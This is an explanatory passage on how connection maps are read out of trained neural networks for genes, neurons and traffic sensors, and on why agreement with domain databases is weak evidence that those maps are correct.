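# Checking a model's learned connections against domain knowledge when the true connections are unknown

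## What is compared, and why the true connections are unknown

Scientists in several fields train neural networks on simultaneous measurements of many things, such as the activity of thousands of genes or the firing of hundreds of neurons. To work out which of those things influence which, they extract a table of connections from the trained network. They then compare the table with what their field already knows, and if the two agree, they tend to trust the whole table, including the parts that nobody has checked. This comparison is often the only validation the table gets, because the full set of true connections is usually unknown.

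In *scGPT*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on gene activity in 33 million human cells, then applied it to an experiment that had suppressed the gene DDIT3 in leukaemia cells. DDIT3 is a regulator, a gene whose protein turns the activity of other genes up or down. Cui and colleagues used scores inside the model to list the 20 genes that DDIT3 influenced most, and looked them up in ChIP-Atlas, a public database of where regulator proteins attach to DNA. All 20 appear there as targets of DDIT3. For a second regulator, BHLHE40, 19 of 20 did. They concluded that the model's ability to reflect known biology "provides confidence in its capacity to uncover meaningful insights".

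Other papers have adopted both the procedure and the inference. *GeneCompass*, a 2024 paper on another gene model, applied the scGPT method to DDIT3, BHLHE40 and a third regulator, and took the result as a sign that the model preserves relationships between genes. A July 2026 review, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, still presents the BHLHE40 overlap as demonstrating "biological consistency".

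### Items, edges, maps and references

The items in this example are genes, but they can also be neurons or sensors. An edge is one scored or recorded connection between two items, such as DDIT3 and one of its 20 genes. A connection map is a table of scores extracted from a trained model, with one score for each pair of items. The map in *Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) covers 2,361 genes, so it is a 2,361-by-2,361 table with about 5.6 million scores.

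The reference is the body of domain knowledge that researchers compare the map with. Cui and colleagues used ChIP-Atlas, which pools more than 70,000 public datasets from six organisms, according to the 2018 paper *ChIP‐Atlas*. Ground truth is the complete and correct set of connections in the real system. A reference has gaps and errors, so a map can disagree with it and still be right.

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Ota's model, which is small, has about 21 million weights. None of them is labeled "DDIT3 acts on this gene" or anything similar, so researchers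 need a read-out method, a procedure that turns the trained model into a connection map.

Many read-out methods use attention. The gene models above are transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, and Cui and colleagues treat a gene as a word and a cell as a sentence. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each item and updates that list by mixing in information from other items. Attention is the set of weights in this mix. From each gene's current list, the model computes three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one gene's query by another gene's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products; a larger sum means a better match. It then converts a gene's sums into positive weights that add up to 1. If a gene's weights are 0.6 for DDIT3, 0.3 for a second gene and 0.1 for a third, its update consists of 60% of DDIT3's value, 30% of the second gene's and 10%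 of the third's.

As the 2026 paper *scLong* states, every gene can attend to every other gene, so the calculation yields a full gene-by-gene table of attention scores for each cell. Researchers average these tables over many cells. The result is appealing largely because it has the same form as a connection map. But training rewards the model for predicting gene activity accurately, which does not require a high attention score to mean that one gene regulates another.

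### Wiring, association and effect

*Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya, 2017), a review of methods for neuroscience, distinguishes three meanings of "connection". Physical wiring means actual contacts, the synapses between neurons. For genes, the nearest counterpart is a regulator protein bound to the DNA near its target. Statistical association, which neuroscientists call functional connectivity, means that two measurements vary together. Effective connectivity is how much a small change in one item changes another, as computed from a model or measured in the system. The review uses this last term more strictly, for direct influence only, excluding influence that passes through other items.

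A three-item example shows how association and effective connectivity can differ. Suppose A drives both B and C, and there is no link between B and C. A has a variance of 1, and B and C each equal A plus their own independent noise, also with a variance of 1. A then correlates with both B and C at about 0.71, and B and C correlate with each other at 0.5. Raising B directly would not change C, so the effective connectivity from B to C is zero. The correlation between them comes entirely from A.

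In this simple case, the false link is the weakest of the three. Some methods for inferring gene networks rely on this and delete the weakest link in every triangle of associated genes. Ku, Duggal and colleagues (2012), in *Interpreting Patterns of Gene Expression*, checked the rule on recorded links in two organisms. They collected triplets in which a regulator controls two genes that have no recorded link to each other. The unlinked pair sometimes had the weakest association in the bacterium *E. coli*, but almost never in yeast.

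One possible reason is that these experiments measure a regulator's RNA, while its protein does the regulating, and the levels of the two can differ. The three-item example shows the effect of such a mismatch. If the measurement of A carries extra noise with a variance of 4, the measured correlation between A and B drops to about 0.32, below the 0.5 between B and C. The weakest-side rule would then delete a true link and keep the false one.

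Ku and colleagues also asked what a strong association between two genes usually indicates. In yeast, it predicted a shared regulator better than it predicted direct regulation, at every threshold and against all four references they tried. In *E. coli*, it predicted direct regulation better among the most strongly associated pairs. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models*, adds two other sources of association, common responses to the environment and the mix of cell types in a sample. If a sample contains both T cells and B cells, genes that are active only in T cells will rise and fall together across it whether or not any of them regulates another.

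Chains can also be mistaken for direct links. If A drives B and B drives C, changing A changes C even though A does not act on C directly. Experiments that disable a gene do not remove this ambiguity. *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks* showed this in 2022 on benchmark networks with known answers. Data from disabled genes let its inference method discard most false edges caused by a shared regulator, but most of the remaining errors were in chains.

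Wiring can also exist without a visible effect. A synapse leaves no trace in a recording if the sending neuron is inactive, or if other neurons strongly inhibit the receiving one. Ku and colleagues likewise caution that a protein can bind near a gene without regulating it. The DDIT3 result is based on the model's attention scores and binding sites from ChIP-Atlas, but Cui and colleagues were interested in regulation, which is an effect. Agreement between the scores and the binding sites supports a claim about regulation only with further assumptions.

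### Does the map describe the model, and does the model describe the world?

Comparing the map directly with the reference merges two questions that can have different answers: whether the map correctly describes what the model computes, and whether what the model computes corresponds to the real system.

A map can be faithful to a model that has learned something other than the real connections. In the three-item example with the noisy measurement of A, the best linear prediction of C from the other two items gives B four times the weight of A, although B has no effect on C. A model that makes this prediction relies on B, so a map with a strong edge from B to C describes the model correctly. Relying on B also improves the model's predictions, because B is a better clue to C than the noisy measurement of A. The edge is wrong only if it is read as a claim that B influences C in the world.

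Conversely, an attention table can closely resemble a database even when the model's predictions depend mainly on other parts of the network. The table would then look biologically correct but misrepresent how the model makes its predictions.

Ota's paper makes both kinds of claim. It describes the attention maps as showing which genes and stretches of DNA the model relies on, and it also reports that they recover known regulatory structure. It connects the two claims by arguing that, to predict how gene B changes after a disturbance at location A, "the model must internalize the regulatory relationship between A and B". This is too strong, because a model could also predict well by learning which genes react to almost any disturbance, which requires no knowledge specific to A. The paper also provides evidence beyond attention, including a calculation of how sensitive the model's outputs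 are to each input gene. This helps answer what the model relies on, but it cannot by itself show that a cell has the same sensitivities.

The two questions can be tested separately. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied both tests to Geneformer, another transformer for gene data. The first test, an ablation, disabled the attention components that best matched a database and measured whether prediction got worse. The second compared the attention scores with results from laboratory experiments that had suppressed individual genes in living cells and recorded which other genes responded.

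### The usual argument, step by step

The reasoning from agreement to trust is rarely written out. In full it runs roughly as follows:

1. The map agrees with known edges.
2. Agreement of this kind would be unlikely unless the model had learned the real connections.
3. So the edges that appear in the map but not in the reference deserve belief.

Each step can be tested. The first can be measured, though the result depends on the scoring rule, the reference and the choice of cases. Two regulators with 20 genes each make a small sample. A stronger test would fix the scoring rule in advance and apply it to every regulator in the database. scGPT's own tutorial, *GRN Inference on Pre-trained Model*, makes a more modest claim for a related check, using the term "soft validation" for testing whether groups of genes found by the model are active in particular cell types.

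How strongly agreement with domain knowledge suggests that a model has learned the real connections depends on how probable that agreement is if the model has learned them, compared with how probable it is if the model has not. Suppose someone starts at even odds that the model has learned them, and agreement is 95% likely if it has. If agreement is only 5% likely when the model has not learned them, seeing it moves the odds to 19 to 1. If it is 80% likely, the odds move only to about 6 to 5. Researchers can't get this second probability from the agreement itself, so they have to estimate it by working out how well a map of connections would score if it contained no information about the real ones.

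One check is to repeat the analysis without the model. TranscriptFormer is a gene model whose developers used it to identify links between regulators and their targets. They generated artificial cells with the model and counted how often a regulator and a gene appeared together. In *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) repeated the analysis directly on suitably normalised measurements to find out whether the same links were already visible in the data. If they are, finding them in the model's output shows little about what the model has added.

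The third step assumes that the model does as well on unstudied pairs as on well-studied ones. Researchers can test this with new experiments on edges that the reference lacks, but few do so before relying on the map. In the evaluation of Geneformer, Kendiukhov says that several assumptions behind current practice are largely untested, including that attention reflects causal regulation, that its predictions match experimental results, and that findings in one biological context carry over to another.

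### Why nobody has the true connections

The true connections between genes are unknown partly because there is no single set of them to find. A regulator can act on a gene in one type of cell but not in another. *ScReNI*, a 2025 paper on inferring networks for individual cells, looked at two regulators specific to certain immune cells. The ChIP-Atlas database listed 1,619 targets for EBF1 in memory B cells and 755 for FOXP3 in regulatory T cells, and the method recovered EBF1's listed targets in memory B cells but not in other cell types. A complete answer would therefore need a separate set of connections for each cell type, and probably for each state a cell passes through.

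Without those tables, differences between cell types are hard to interpret. In the residual-stream paper, Kendiukhov tested whether the similarity of two genes' internal representations in scGPT helps to predict recorded links. It helped most in one class of T cells and did not detectably help in one type of lung cell. Kendiukhov suggests that T cells may have stronger regulatory programmes, but does not rule out that the database covers some cell lineages more thoroughly than others.

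In neuroscience, the main obstacle is that recordings miss most neurons. According to Magrans de Abril and colleagues, electrode arrays in 2017 could record a few hundred neurons at around 10,000 samples per second. Optical imaging could record about 100,000 neurons, or some 80% of a zebrafish brain, but at less than one sample per second, which is too slow to show which neuron fired first. Any unrecorded neuron can act like A in the example above and create an apparent link between two neurons that aren't connected.

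A connectome, a wiring diagram made by tracing neurons and their contacts, shows which neurons are physically connected. Anatomists have completed connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. But a connectome is not enough to determine effective connectivity, because the effect of a synapse depends on what the surrounding neurons are doing.

Testing every pair directly is not feasible. Magrans de Abril and colleagues call the verification of all pairwise synapses "extremely laborious". Geneticists, however, can suppress one gene and measure thousands of others, which fills a whole row of the table in a single experiment. The data that Kendiukhov used for Geneformer cover the suppression of 2,024 genes in more than 640,000 cells. But all of those cells belong to one leukaemia line, and the responses mix direct effects with effects that pass through other genes.

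Testing combinations of genes requires many more experiments. There are 5,565 ways to disturb one or two of 105 genes, and the experiment that Cui and colleagues used had covered 236 of them. Experimental results can also conflict. Ota notes that only 56% of the genes that responded to suppression of the regulator GFI1B in one screen replicated in an independent screen of the same cell line. For the other 44%, it is unclear from the two screens whether the first picked up noise or the second missed a real effect.

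## How a connection map is read out of a trained model

One trained model can yield several connection maps, depending on the read-out method. Researchers usually take a table of edge weights learned as part of the model, average the model's attention weights, calculate how steeply each output responds to each input, or remove an item and see which predictions change. From here on, the entry in row i and column j of a map describes the connection from item j to item i.

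### Edge weights learned along with a forecast

Models that forecast many sensors at once, such as traffic detectors on a road network, often contain an explicit table of edge weights, called an adjacency matrix. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastGrapher*, use a popular formula from an earlier traffic model, Graph WaveNet:

A = softmax(ReLU(E₁E₂ᵀ))

E₁ and E₂ each hold a short list of trainable numbers for every sensor. The product E₁E₂ᵀ gives each pair of sensors a raw score by multiplying one sensor's list in E₁ by the other's list in E₂, entry by entry, and adding the results. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so each row adds up to 1. If the raw scores in a row are −1, 2, −1 and 0, ReLU turns them into 0, 2, 0 and 0, and softmax gives about 0.71 for the second sensor and 0.10 for each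 of the others.

Softmax turns a score of zero into e⁰ = 1 before dividing, so weak connections that the ReLU step sets to zero still get a positive weight, although Cai and colleagues describe that step as pruning them. In a row of 200 sensors where one has a raw score of 2 and the rest have zero, the strong edge gets less than 4% of the weight and the other 199 share the rest. A researcher who wants a list of edges therefore has to add a cutoff. Some models keep the K largest scores for each sensor, which gives every sensor K edges however many real neighbours it has. *ForecastGrapher* also learns a separate table for each layer (one round of updating), so a researcher has to choose which table to report.

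When a learned connection map fails, its weights typically have little to do with the real links, and they may help the forecast or have no use at all. Zügner, Aubet and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting*, checked for this on two traffic datasets where they could build a reference graph from road distances. In the MTGNN model, the correlation between learned edge scores and the road graph was −0.015 on one dataset and −0.008 on the other. Replacing the learned graph with a random one changed the forecasting error by 0.03% or less. The researchers suspect that the sensors' lists hardly trained, because keeping only the top K scores blocks most of the training signal.

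Giving MTGNN the road graph instead reduced its error by about 10% and 6%, so the true roads were useful to the model even though training had not found them. Another model, GTS, forecast slightly worse with the road graph than with the graph it had learned, which was also uncorrelated with the roads. A graph can evidently be good for forecasting without resembling the physical network. *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series* (2022) likewise reports that a random adjacency matrix is often competitive on traffic benchmarks. Road distance is also an imperfect reference, since traffic at two distant points can be related.

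Some edges come and go, such as roads that sometimes close. For such edges, *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty* (Manenti, Zambon and Alippi, 2024) proves that minimising the error of a single best forecast does not guarantee learning how often each edge is present. Suppose a sensor reads 1 when an edge is present and 0 when it is absent. The forecast with the smallest average absolute error is the median, which is 1 whenever the edge is present more than half the time. A model that gives the edge a 60% chance of being present and a model that gives it 95% both forecast 1, so their training error is the same. The paper also shows that comparing the whole spread of forecasts with the data can recover the right frequencies, provided that the rest of the model is correct.

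### Averaged attention

A learned adjacency matrix of this kind is the same for every input. Attention, by contrast, gives a new table for each input, in each layer and in each head. (Heads are attention calculations that run side by side within a layer.) The usual map is the average of all of them:

S(i, j) = mean of a(i, j) over inputs, layers and heads

Here a(i, j) is the weight of item j in the update of item i. For gene models, *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that sums over layers instead, which produces the same ranking.

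Turning this average into a list of edges requires several more choices. The table below shows invented attention weights for four items, with head 1 before the slash and head 2 after it. For each head, the weights in a row add up to 1.

| Item updated | from A | from B | from C | from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
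| C | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| D | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.7 |

Averaging the heads gives:

| Item updated | from A | from B | from C | from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The next step is to drop the diagonal, which holds each item's weight on itself. Many references record links without a direction, so the map needs one score per pair to match them. Symmetrising by averaging the two directions gives C–D a score of (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35. The first column of scores below shows these averages for all six pairs, with A–B on top. The second column uses the larger of the two directions instead. The third takes the larger of the two heads' weights first, then averages the two directions.

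| Pair | Average heads, average directions | Average heads, larger direction | Larger head, average directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C–D | 0.35 | **0.60** | 0.35 |
| B–D | 0.325 | 0.35 | **0.65** |
| A–C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| A–D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B–C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The three recipes each rank a different edge first, and each recipe is defensible. Keeping the larger value of the two directions makes sense if real influence mostly runs one way, as it does from a regulator to its target. If heads specialise, it makes sense to keep the larger value across heads, since averaging would dilute an edge that only one head carries. The resulting map also depends on the threshold. All three recipes keep the same three pairs at a cutoff of 0.3, but at 0.38 the first keeps only A–B, while the other two each keep A–B and a second edge, which differs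 between them.

Attention also has more basic limitations that no recipe of this sort removes. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention does not depend on which output one asks about, and that it captures only one step of the computation. After the first layer, each item's list of numbers already contains information from other items. Suppose A takes half of its update from B in layer 1, and C takes 80% of its update from A in layer 2. If nothing else in the network mattered, 40% of C's update would have come from B, even if C's attention to B were zero in both layers. A high weight can also have almost no effect if the value it multiplies is close to zero.

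### A test on data with known interactions

Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, tested maps of this kind on data whose true connections were known. The data was tabular, like a spreadsheet, and the items in the maps were its columns, or features. Developers of models for such data often display the learned interactions and argue that they make sense given the names of the features. Dubbeldam and colleagues instead generated six datasets from graphs of ten features, three with only linear relationships and three with nonlinear ones. An edge in these graphs means that two features remain associated once all the others are known. This is not quite the same as a causal link, because two causes of the same effect also count as connected.

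Dubbeldam and colleagues trained four models to predict one feature, the target, from the other nine. T2G-Former, INCE and FiGNN are graph-based models with explicit interaction weights. FT-Transformer is an ordinary transformer, so its map comes from attention, which they averaged over test examples, heads and layers. They then set the diagonal of this map to zero and divided each row by its largest remaining entry. They scored every model's map with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without an edge. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they ran BDgraph, a statistical method designed to find the graph itself. The ranges below cover training sets of 1,000 to 4,000 rows.

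| Method | Linear data, three graphs | Nonlinear, graph 1 | Nonlinear, graph 2 | Nonlinear, graph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.45–0.52 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.44–0.48 |
| T2G-Former | 0.50–0.56 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.54–0.55 |
| INCE | 0.47–0.54 | 0.58–0.67 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.47–0.53 |
| FiGNN | 0.40–0.52 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.40–0.41 |
| BDgraph | 0.95–1.00 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.65–0.67 |

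Averaged over the datasets, the four neural networks did about as well as guessing, and training on up to 100,000 rows from two of the datasets did not change this. Results varied considerably between datasets, though. On the first nonlinear graph, FT-Transformer's attention did better than BDgraph, so a researcher who tested only that graph might have concluded that attention recovers interactions. On the second nonlinear graph, unconnected pairs tended to score higher than connected ones. Yet with 4,000 rows from that graph, FT-Transformer explained 87% of the variance in the target, so a model can predict accurately even when its connection map is inaccurate.

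Two features of the design make this result weaker evidence against the models. First, the models were trained only to predict the target, and only one pair in five includes it. Training therefore did little to encourage them to learn the other edges, whereas BDgraph fits all the features together. Training gene models to fill in many different genes does more to encourage learning links throughout the table, so the result may not fully apply to them. Second, FiGNN's map has no entry for the target. Dubbeldam and colleagues filled that row and column with zeros, which puts the target's true edges at the bottom of the ranking and probably explains some of FiGNN's scores below 0.5.

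They then imposed the true structure by blocking every interaction without a true edge, and trained the models again. This mostly improved predictions, especially when data was scarce. On the first nonlinear dataset with 1,000 rows, the share of variance explained rose from 0.61 to 0.70 for T2G-Former and from 0.62 to 0.69 for INCE, but only from 0.69 to 0.70 for FT-Transformer. FiGNN did not benefit. With 4,000 rows, the gains were about 0.02 or less. Dubbeldam and colleagues call correct structure a core driver of performance, which seems too strong because TabPFN, a pretrained model, reached 0.72 on the same 1,000 rows with no imposed graph. Training for prediction alone only weakly favors the true edges if a model can predict nearly as well without them.

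### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute over whether attention at least describes the model correctly dates from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which reports experiments on text classifiers. Most of these were recurrent networks, which read words in order, with attention on top. The experiments changed only the attention weights of the trained classifiers. In one example, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. In the same example, this search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the two words cannot both be the main reason for the same prediction.

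Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), replied that this procedure detaches the weights from the part of the model that computes them. A search can set each weight freely, but a model computes all its weights from shared parameters and may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that these adversarial weights perform less reliably than learned ones. So the existence of alternatives does not prove that the learned weights are meaningless.

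The reply is fair, but it only partly reassures someone reading a connection map, because the map treats the particular weights as measurements. Jain and Wallace showed that quite different weights can produce nearly the same output. One likely reason is that a recurrent network has already mixed information from neighbouring words before attention is applied, much as the deeper layers of a transformer work on lists that are already mixed.

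Later tests have not settled the matter. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes experiments by Serrano and Smith, who concluded that attention is not a fail-safe indicator of importance. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that an explanation should also get the direction of an effect right. Attention weights are never negative, so on their own they cannot distinguish a gene that activates another from one that represses it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the early studies mostly concerned classifiers rather than models that generate text.

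*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to an expert, and faithful if it identifies what the model uses. Comparing an attention map with domain knowledge tests only plausibility.

Attention can also be informative about individual features but not about pairs of them. According to Dubbeldam and colleagues, the developers of FT-Transformer compared its average attention with integrated gradients, a measure of feature importance based on derivatives, and found that the two ranked features similarly on some real datasets. Yet the same architecture produced the near-random interaction maps in the table above.

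### Derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs

The Jacobian starts from the model's output instead of its internal weights. Each entry is a derivative:

J(i, j) = ∂fᵢ / ∂xⱼ

Here fᵢ is the model's prediction for item i and xⱼ is the input for item j. If raising xⱼ by 0.01 raises the prediction for i by 0.02, the entry is about 2. Unlike an attention weight, the entry has a sign, and it includes every route through the network from input j to output i. This makes it the natural way to compute effective connectivity from a model. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) uses it this way on a simulated zebrafish.

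In a nonlinear model, the Jacobian depends on the input. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025), which studies models of brain responses, therefore computes a separate matrix for each test example. Combining these into one map requires averaging, and an effect that is positive in half the examples and equally negative in the other half averages to zero. A derivative can also be near zero because the response has levelled off. If a neuron is already firing at its maximum, a small increase in input has no effect, even though cutting off the input would silence it.

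A more serious problem is that accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives. The functions x and x + 0.01 sin(300x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between −2 and 4. If the true function were the first and a model learned the second, it would predict almost perfectly but sometimes get even the sign of the connection wrong.

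Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, found this failure in networks trained on simulated chaotic systems. On one three-variable system with 10% noise in the training data, a network given standard training was moderately accurate about how the system moves at each point, but its Jacobians were "completely erroneous". They greatly reduced the error by also training the model to reproduce how clusters of nearby points spread out or contract over time. They could measure the error because they knew the equations. Nobody can check the Jacobians this way with real recordings, and good forecasts would not reveal the problem.

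Researchers often process the Jacobian further before the comparison. *A Universal Space of Brain Dynamics for Unveiling Cognitive Transitions* (2026) derives a 426-by-426 Jacobian from a model of brain scans, whose columns describe how each brain area influences the rest. It then correlates the columns with each other and compares the resulting table with anatomical wiring and functional connectivity. A high score in this table means that two areas have similar influence on the rest of the brain, not that either influences the other. Agreement with the wiring would therefore not directly test the influences in the original Jacobian.

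### Removing an item or a connection

Removal replaces the small change with a large one. The model makes its prediction twice, once with the original input and once with item j set to zero, and the score is the difference:

R(i, j) = fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x with xⱼ = 0)

Removing an input from a gene model imitates a laboratory experiment that disables a gene. Removal can rank inputs differently from the Jacobian, even in a simple linear model. Suppose the prediction for gene C is 2A + 0.5B, and in a given cell A is 0.1 and B is 4. The derivatives are 2 and 0.5, so the Jacobian ranks A first. Removing A changes the prediction by 0.2 and removing B changes it by 2, so removal ranks B first. Both scores are correct, but the Jacobian measures the effect per unit of change, while removal measures the contribution of the amount present in that cell.

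Qi and colleagues object to zeroing because it disturbs highly active genes more than less active ones, so the genes' scores are not comparable. They instead set all genes to the same artificial value, then change one gene at a time to a series of other values. This makes the disturbances equal in size across genes, but it measures the model's behaviour in a cell that does not exist.

Removal tests have a general weakness, which is that a large change in the output may show only that the altered input was unfamiliar to the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that such a test is valid only if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Some gene models are trained to fill in hidden values, which partly prepares them for missing genes, but a forecasting model may never have been trained on data from a sensor stuck at zero.

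Removal can also miss items that duplicate each other. If a prediction equals the larger of A and B, and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the prediction to 0. A map built from single removals would show no edge from A or B. Finding such cases requires removing items in combination, and 100 items form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets.

The same procedure can test whether the model needs a connection rather than an item, by setting one entry of an adjacency matrix or attention table to zero and running the model again. But a small effect is hard to interpret, because the information may still reach its destination through another item or a later layer. In the chain from B through A to C, deleting a direct edge from B to C could leave the prediction for C intact even if B is its main source.

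## Different connections can fit the same data

Different read-out methods can produce different maps of the same trained model. Even a perfect method could produce different maps of two equally accurate models trained on the same data, because the models may have learned different connections. A researcher who compares only one of the models with domain knowledge can't know whether the other would have agreed as well.

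A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the available data. *Think before you fit* (2025) defines a systems biology model as identifiable if different parameter values lead to different probability distributions for the observations. If two sets of connection strengths lead to the same distribution, no amount of data of that kind can show which set is right.

### Two inputs that always match

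Suppose genes A and B are equally active in each cell of the training data, and a linear model predicts the activity of gene C as a weighted sum of theirs. If C's activity always equals A's, the weights (1, 0) predict it perfectly from A alone. Any other pair of weights that adds up to 1, such as (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), predicts it just as well. Depending on the pair, a connection map could show an edge from A, an edge from B or two weaker edges. With the weights (3, −2), it would show B repressing C.

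The pair of weights the model learns depends on its random starting weights. Because the inputs are identical, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. A model that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Two researchers running the same program could therefore report different edges as the strongest. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights, as many programs do, would bring both models close to (0.5, 0.5). This would make the result reproducible, but it would still be wrong if only A acts on C.

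An experiment that lowers A without changing B would distinguish the three models, because they predict different effects on C. Lowering A by 1 lowers the predicted C by 1 with the weights (1, 0), by 0.5 with (0.5, 0.5) and not at all with (0, 1). Measuring more cells in which A and B match would not help, because all three models make the same prediction for those cells.

Real inputs are more often nearly identical than exactly identical, so the amount of data matters. If A and B each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.99, and C contains noise with a variance of 1, the standard error of each estimated weight is about 0.71 with 100 samples, which is too large to distinguish a weight of 1 from 0. With 10,000 samples, it falls to about 0.07. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) calls this practical unidentifiability and notes that more informative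 data can overcome it. Structural unidentifiability comes from the model and the choice of measurements, so researchers have to measure something else or change the model.

### A hidden layer that can rotate

Connections inside a network can be ambiguous even if its response to every possible input is known. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps:

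ŷ = W₂W₁x

W₁ converts the inputs x into the values of a hidden layer, and W₂ converts those into the outputs ŷ. For any invertible matrix Q, such as a rotation, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁.

For example, suppose a network passes input A through hidden unit 1 to output A, and input B through hidden unit 2 to output B, with every weight equal to 1. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees connects each input to both hidden units and each hidden unit to both outputs, with weights of about 0.71 or −0.71. Input A now reaches output B by two routes, whose strengths of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel. The network behaves exactly as before, but a map of the connections from inputs to hidden units has four edges instead of two.

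Both networks have the same Jacobian from inputs to outputs, and removing an input has the same effect in both, so this ambiguity affects only maps taken from inside the network. With the two matching genes, the Jacobian is ambiguous too, because the models respond differently to combinations of A and B that never occurred in training.

Braun and colleagues chose weights that made a network's hidden-layer activity form the shape of an elephant while the network still performed its task perfectly. Requiring low error on new data or robustness to noisy inputs did not remove this freedom to choose the weights. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights did restrict the hidden layer to activity patterns that reflect the task, although these patterns could still be rotated. Accurate prediction, even on unseen data, is therefore weak evidence for a particular set of internal connections.

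Some tasks leave less freedom in the choice of connections. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, trained all 4,096 possible wirings of four neurons on all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four inputs. Only a small fraction of the wirings could compute most of the functions perfectly, so a perfect solution narrows down the wiring. But most wirings reached high accuracy on most functions. Models of genes and neurons are only approximately accurate, so their accuracy rules out fewer wirings than a perfect solution would.

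### Nearly equal fits in the motor cortex

Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2023) faced this problem with real recordings in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*. Electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex of two macaques as they prepared and then made arm movements toward one of eight targets. Many of these neurons are more active for some directions than for others. This could be because other brain areas send direction-specific signals, or because neurons that prefer similar directions excite each other through connections within the motor cortex, called recurrent connections.

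The researchers built a model that allows both recurrent connections and external inputs, and fitted the strengths of each. The model had to reproduce the average activity over time and how strongly the activity was concentrated around the target's direction. The error was essentially the same across a wide range of connection strengths, from no recurrent connections to strong, direction-specific ones.

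The activity of individual neurons was almost indistinguishable between the two kinds of network, so comparing it hardly helped. Canonical correlation, which measures how well the shared patterns in two sets of activity line up, slightly favored recurrent connections. It averaged 0.82 during movement for a strongly recurrent network and 0.74 for one driven only by external inputs.

To choose among the solutions, Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues added a penalty for large external inputs, arguing that long-range signals probably use more energy than local ones. With a moderate penalty, the solutions clustered, with weak direction-specific connections for the pattern of activity seen during preparation and strong ones for the pattern seen during movement. Data from the second monkey gave similar results. Many solutions remained when the penalty was too small, and the model fitted poorly when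 it was too large.

The inferred connections thus depend on an assumption about energy as well as on the recordings. Using such an assumption is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, and it leads to the testable prediction that the inputs to the motor cortex carry little information about direction during movement. Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues cite earlier experiments in monkeys and mice that are consistent with this prediction. But someone who saw only the final connection strengths and their good fit could easily overestimate how much the recordings had determined those strengths.

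### Neurons that nobody recorded

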